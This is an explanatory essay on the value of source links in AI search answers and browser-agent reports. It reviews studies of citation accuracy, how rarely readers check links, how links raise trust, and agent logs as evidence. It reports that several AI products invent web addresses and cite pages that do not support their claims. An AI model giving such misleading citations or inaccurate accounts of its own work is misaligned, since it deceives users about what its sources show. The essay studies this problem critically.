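Missing sources can do more harm when one agent acts on another's answer. Suppose the first agent finds a desk and passes "Lind desk, white, $179" to a second agent that places the order. Without the product page's address, the second agent has to search for the desk again and may buy the wrong size. It also can't go straight to the original page to check whether the price has risen before ordering.

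Errors also build up if nobody checks. If three agents in a row each pass on correct information 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final result is right only about 73% of the time (0.9³). Including the source's web address with the claim lets each agent catch the previous one's mistake with little effort.

### How accurate citations are

Links could still do more harm than good if they made readers more confident than the sources justified. Studies of citation accuracy show that this is a real danger.

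In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that an average of 51.5% of sentences were fully supported across four products. The average was low largely because of YouChat, at 11.1%. The other three ranged from 58.7% to 68.7% and averaged 65%, so about a third of their sentences still lacked full support.

In 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search products excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. According to The Decoder's *Study finds AI search engines struggle with news attribution*, the products answered more than 60% of these queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Grok 3 and Gemini invented web addresses in more than half of cases. But identifying an article from an excerpt is an unusual task, and a product may do better when it cites pages it has just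 found.

More recent studies have checked far more citations. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, audited AI search engines and deep research products. The table gives their main results next to those of the studies already introduced:

| Study | What the researchers checked | Result |
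| --- | --- | --- |
| Rao and colleagues | Whether 168,021 links from three models worked | 8.2% did not |
| Onweller and colleagues | Links in reports by 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 94–100% worked, 81–96% were on topic, 39–77% supported the claim |
| Seo and colleagues | 761,495 citations from ten models | 30.6% distorted the source |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | 98,020 claims | The cited pages did not support 11.0% |
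| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citations in AI search and deep research products | 40–80% were accurate |

Most links now work and lead to a page on the right topic, but the page often doesn't support the claim. A quick glance at the page may therefore falsely reassure readers, who have to look for the specific fact to check the claim.

Rao and colleagues found that the rate of dead links varied by field, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where a reader may have the most reason to check an answer.

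Some of the scores for factual support may be too low. The program that Onweller and colleagues built treats a citation at the end of a passage as the source for all the uncited sentences before it, although it may be the source for only the last one. The program also counts a claim as unsupported when the judge is uncertain.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report that 97.5% of the statements from Perplexity's deep research product had no support in its listed sources, which is far worse than most of the other results. They warn against treating their automated judge's output as ground truth, and its decisions agreed only moderately with those of human annotators (a correlation of 0.62).

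When Onweller and colleagues let models search more, raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the citations supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over 92% of links still worked and were on topic. The researchers suggest that the models had too much information to combine accurately. Longer research may also lead to more specific claims, which are harder to support. A long report with many working links can therefore be less reliable than a short one.

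### Few people open the links

Readers could protect themselves from bad citations by checking them, but most don't. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and they clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to those results pages.

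The participants also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was an AI Overview (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one) and were more likely to stop browsing (26%, compared with 16%). These differences remained after the researchers accounted for the wording of the search and each person's habits. The AI Overviews may still not have caused the differences, since they might appear mainly when people want a quick fact.

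The 1% figure could be somewhat too low. The researchers collected the result pages in April, after the browsing, so some sources may have changed. They also recorded only the first three sources in each AI Overview. But these limits are unlikely to have hidden widespread checking.

Smaller studies found more checking, perhaps because the participants knew they were being studied. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants. Even then, the students pointed at or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every assistant. The rates were highest with ChatGPT, at about 22% for pointing and 12% for clicking. The students' satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5.

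Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each. Participants who received citations could see the web address by moving the mouse over a citation number. They checked the citations in 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. About 42% of these participants checked at least once.

### Links raise trust, even when they are wrong

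Ding and colleagues also measured how citations affected trust. They split participants into groups that received zero, one or five citations per answer, and some participants got citations taken at random from other people's questions. Participants who saw citations rated the answers as more trustworthy, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations did not raise trust more than one did.

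Participants trusted answers less when they had checked the citations. The experiment doesn't show whether checking lowered their trust or whether they checked because they already had doubts.

In an experiment reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, mostly about public policy. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, such as accuracy and completeness. Adding references increased their trust and their willingness to share the answer, and broken or invented references had the same effect as valid ones.

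References significantly increased trust in the answers on three of the nine topics (jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation). They also led participants to click more and spend longer on the answers, so they encouraged some checking as well as trust.

The two experiments had different results on whether bad references raise trust as much as good ones, which may be because they used different kinds of bad references. An address from someone else's question can look obviously out of place, while an invented reference may look plausible until the reader opens it.

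### What a reader can do with a wrong link

A wrong citation can be worse than none for someone who never opens links, because it makes a false claim more convincing. But leaving out links doesn't necessarily make people careful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people used ChatGPT to answer factual questions. In the first part of the study, ChatGPT's initial answer was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and participants accepted nine of those wrong answers. ChatGPT had given sources in only 17 of the 48 cases.

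Over the whole study, participants gave a right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these cases they had checked sources. One participant had asked how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant noticed only after looking at the sources. In four other cases, people checked the sources and still accepted a wrong answer.

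The researchers then ran a larger experiment in which they controlled whether the answers were correct and whether they had sources. Participants were less likely to rely on wrong answers that came with sources. However, they were not supposed to search for themselves, so the links may have helped them more than they would help someone who could also search.

This result is compatible with the finding that links raise trust. Li and Aral measured how much people said they trusted an answer, while this experiment measured whether people accepted a wrong one. Links could make answers more convincing in general and still help people catch some mistakes.

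A simple calculation shows how poor links can be before they stop saving time. Let f be the time it takes to find a suitable page, r the time to read it, and p the chance that the linked page settles the claim. Without a link, checking takes:

f + r

With a link, the reader opens it first and searches only if the page doesn't settle the matter. The average time is then:

r + (1 − p)(f + r)

The link saves time whenever p is greater than r / (f + r). Suppose it takes three minutes to find a page and half a minute to read it:

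| Chance that the linked page settles the claim | Average time to check |
| --- | --- |
| No link | 3.5 minutes |
| 14% | 3.5 minutes |
| 39% | 2.6 minutes |
| 77% | 1.3 minutes |
| 100% | 0.5 minutes |

The middle values are the lowest and highest rates of factual support that Onweller and colleagues found for the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Even the worst of these models would save a careful reader time. The calculation also understates the benefit, because a page can settle a claim by contradicting it, for example by showing $219 instead of $179.

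Readers can check a sample of citations instead of all of them. If 30.6% of citations distort their sources and the errors are independent, a reader who carefully checks five at random has about an 84% chance of finding at least one bad citation (1 − 0.694⁵), which would be a good reason to distrust the rest. The real chance could be lower because errors may cluster in some answers. Checking five claims without links in the same way would require five new searches.

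One person's check can also help others, for example when an editor opens the links before publishing an article. Links make research on bad citations possible too. Seo and colleagues could measure how often models distort their sources because the models had linked to those sources. Without those links, the distortions might have been just as common, but nobody could have counted them this way.

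People also seem to value sources they seldom open. Worledge and colleagues surveyed 200 people and found that, for high-stakes questions, they preferred search engines to AI models without citations. Their reasons included the variety of sources and knowing where the information came from.

### Is the agent's log enough?

A browser agent produces evidence for its answer even when it gives no links. Its trajectory often includes a screenshot after each action, so someone checking a price in the answer could in principle find the screenshot that shows it.

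An agent's records can be better evidence than a link. In the fellowship task from *Mind2Web 2*, Operator's records showed that it had opened the right page. A user with only the answer would have found a broken link and might have concluded that the agent invented the fellowship.

But the researchers could see the records and had a reason to study them. With many tools, the screenshots go to the developer's software, and the user sees only what the developer chooses to display. Someone who receives the answer in an email usually gets no screenshots. A record of a logged-in session may contain names, addresses or payment details, so the user may not want to pass it on.

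| Evidence | Who can usually see it | Work to check one price | What happens if the page changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link | Anyone with the answer, unless the page needs a login | Open one page | It leads to the new version or stops working |
| Selected screenshot | Anyone who receives the image | Look at one image | It still shows the old version |
| Full log with screenshots | The developer, and sometimes the user | Find the right step first | It keeps whatever the software recorded |

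A full log takes longer to read when the task has more steps. At five seconds per screenshot, 60 steps take five minutes. That is longer than the three and a half minutes it takes to check an unsourced claim in the example above, so the user might be better off ignoring the log and searching. A program could find the right step faster, but the developer could then attach that screenshot to the answer instead.

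Checking an answer also requires separating what the agent saw from what it wrote. A trajectory includes the model's reasoning, and a line such as "confirmed the price on the product page" is another claim by the model. The screenshot of the product page is evidence if the software took it and the price is visible.

If a page changes after the agent's visit, a screenshot still shows what the agent saw, but a link may not. For example, a shop may raise the price of a desk an hour later, and the link would seem to contradict a claim that was true. The screenshot lets the user see that the agent read the page correctly. But the user needs the current price before buying the desk, and the link is better for checking that.

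Links also stop working. Between 5% and 18% of the links that Rao and colleagues tested from ten AI systems were dead, and some of these had led to pages that once existed. Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited addresses, but websites often blocked their program, and a person might have been able to open many of the rest. A link with a dated screenshot lets the user see what the agent saw and what the page shows now. This is worth the extra storage for prices and availability.

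### Bookings and other completed actions

A link to a public page is poor evidence that an agent has done something. Suppose an agent books a table for four at 7 pm on Friday. The restaurant's website shows that the restaurant exists, but not that the agent made the booking. The confirmation page shows the date, time and number of guests, and the user can read it in a few seconds. An email from the restaurant is better, because it comes from the business that has to honour the booking and doesn't depend on the agent's account of what happened.

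The log becomes useful if something goes wrong. If the restaurant charges a cancellation fee, the user may want to know whether the agent saw the terms and ticked a box to accept them. A screenshot of the form would show that, but a link or confirmation number would not.

Screenshots are also better evidence than links for some facts that soon change. If the agent reports that no table was free at 7 pm, a link would show only what is free when the user opens it. A screenshot of the booking calendar, saved when the agent checked, would show what was free then.

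Many tasks need more than one kind of evidence. An agent might report that it has booked a table, that cancellation is free until Thursday, and that the restaurant has a vegetarian menu. The user can check the booking, and perhaps the cancellation terms, in the confirmation email, but needs a link to check the claim about the menu.
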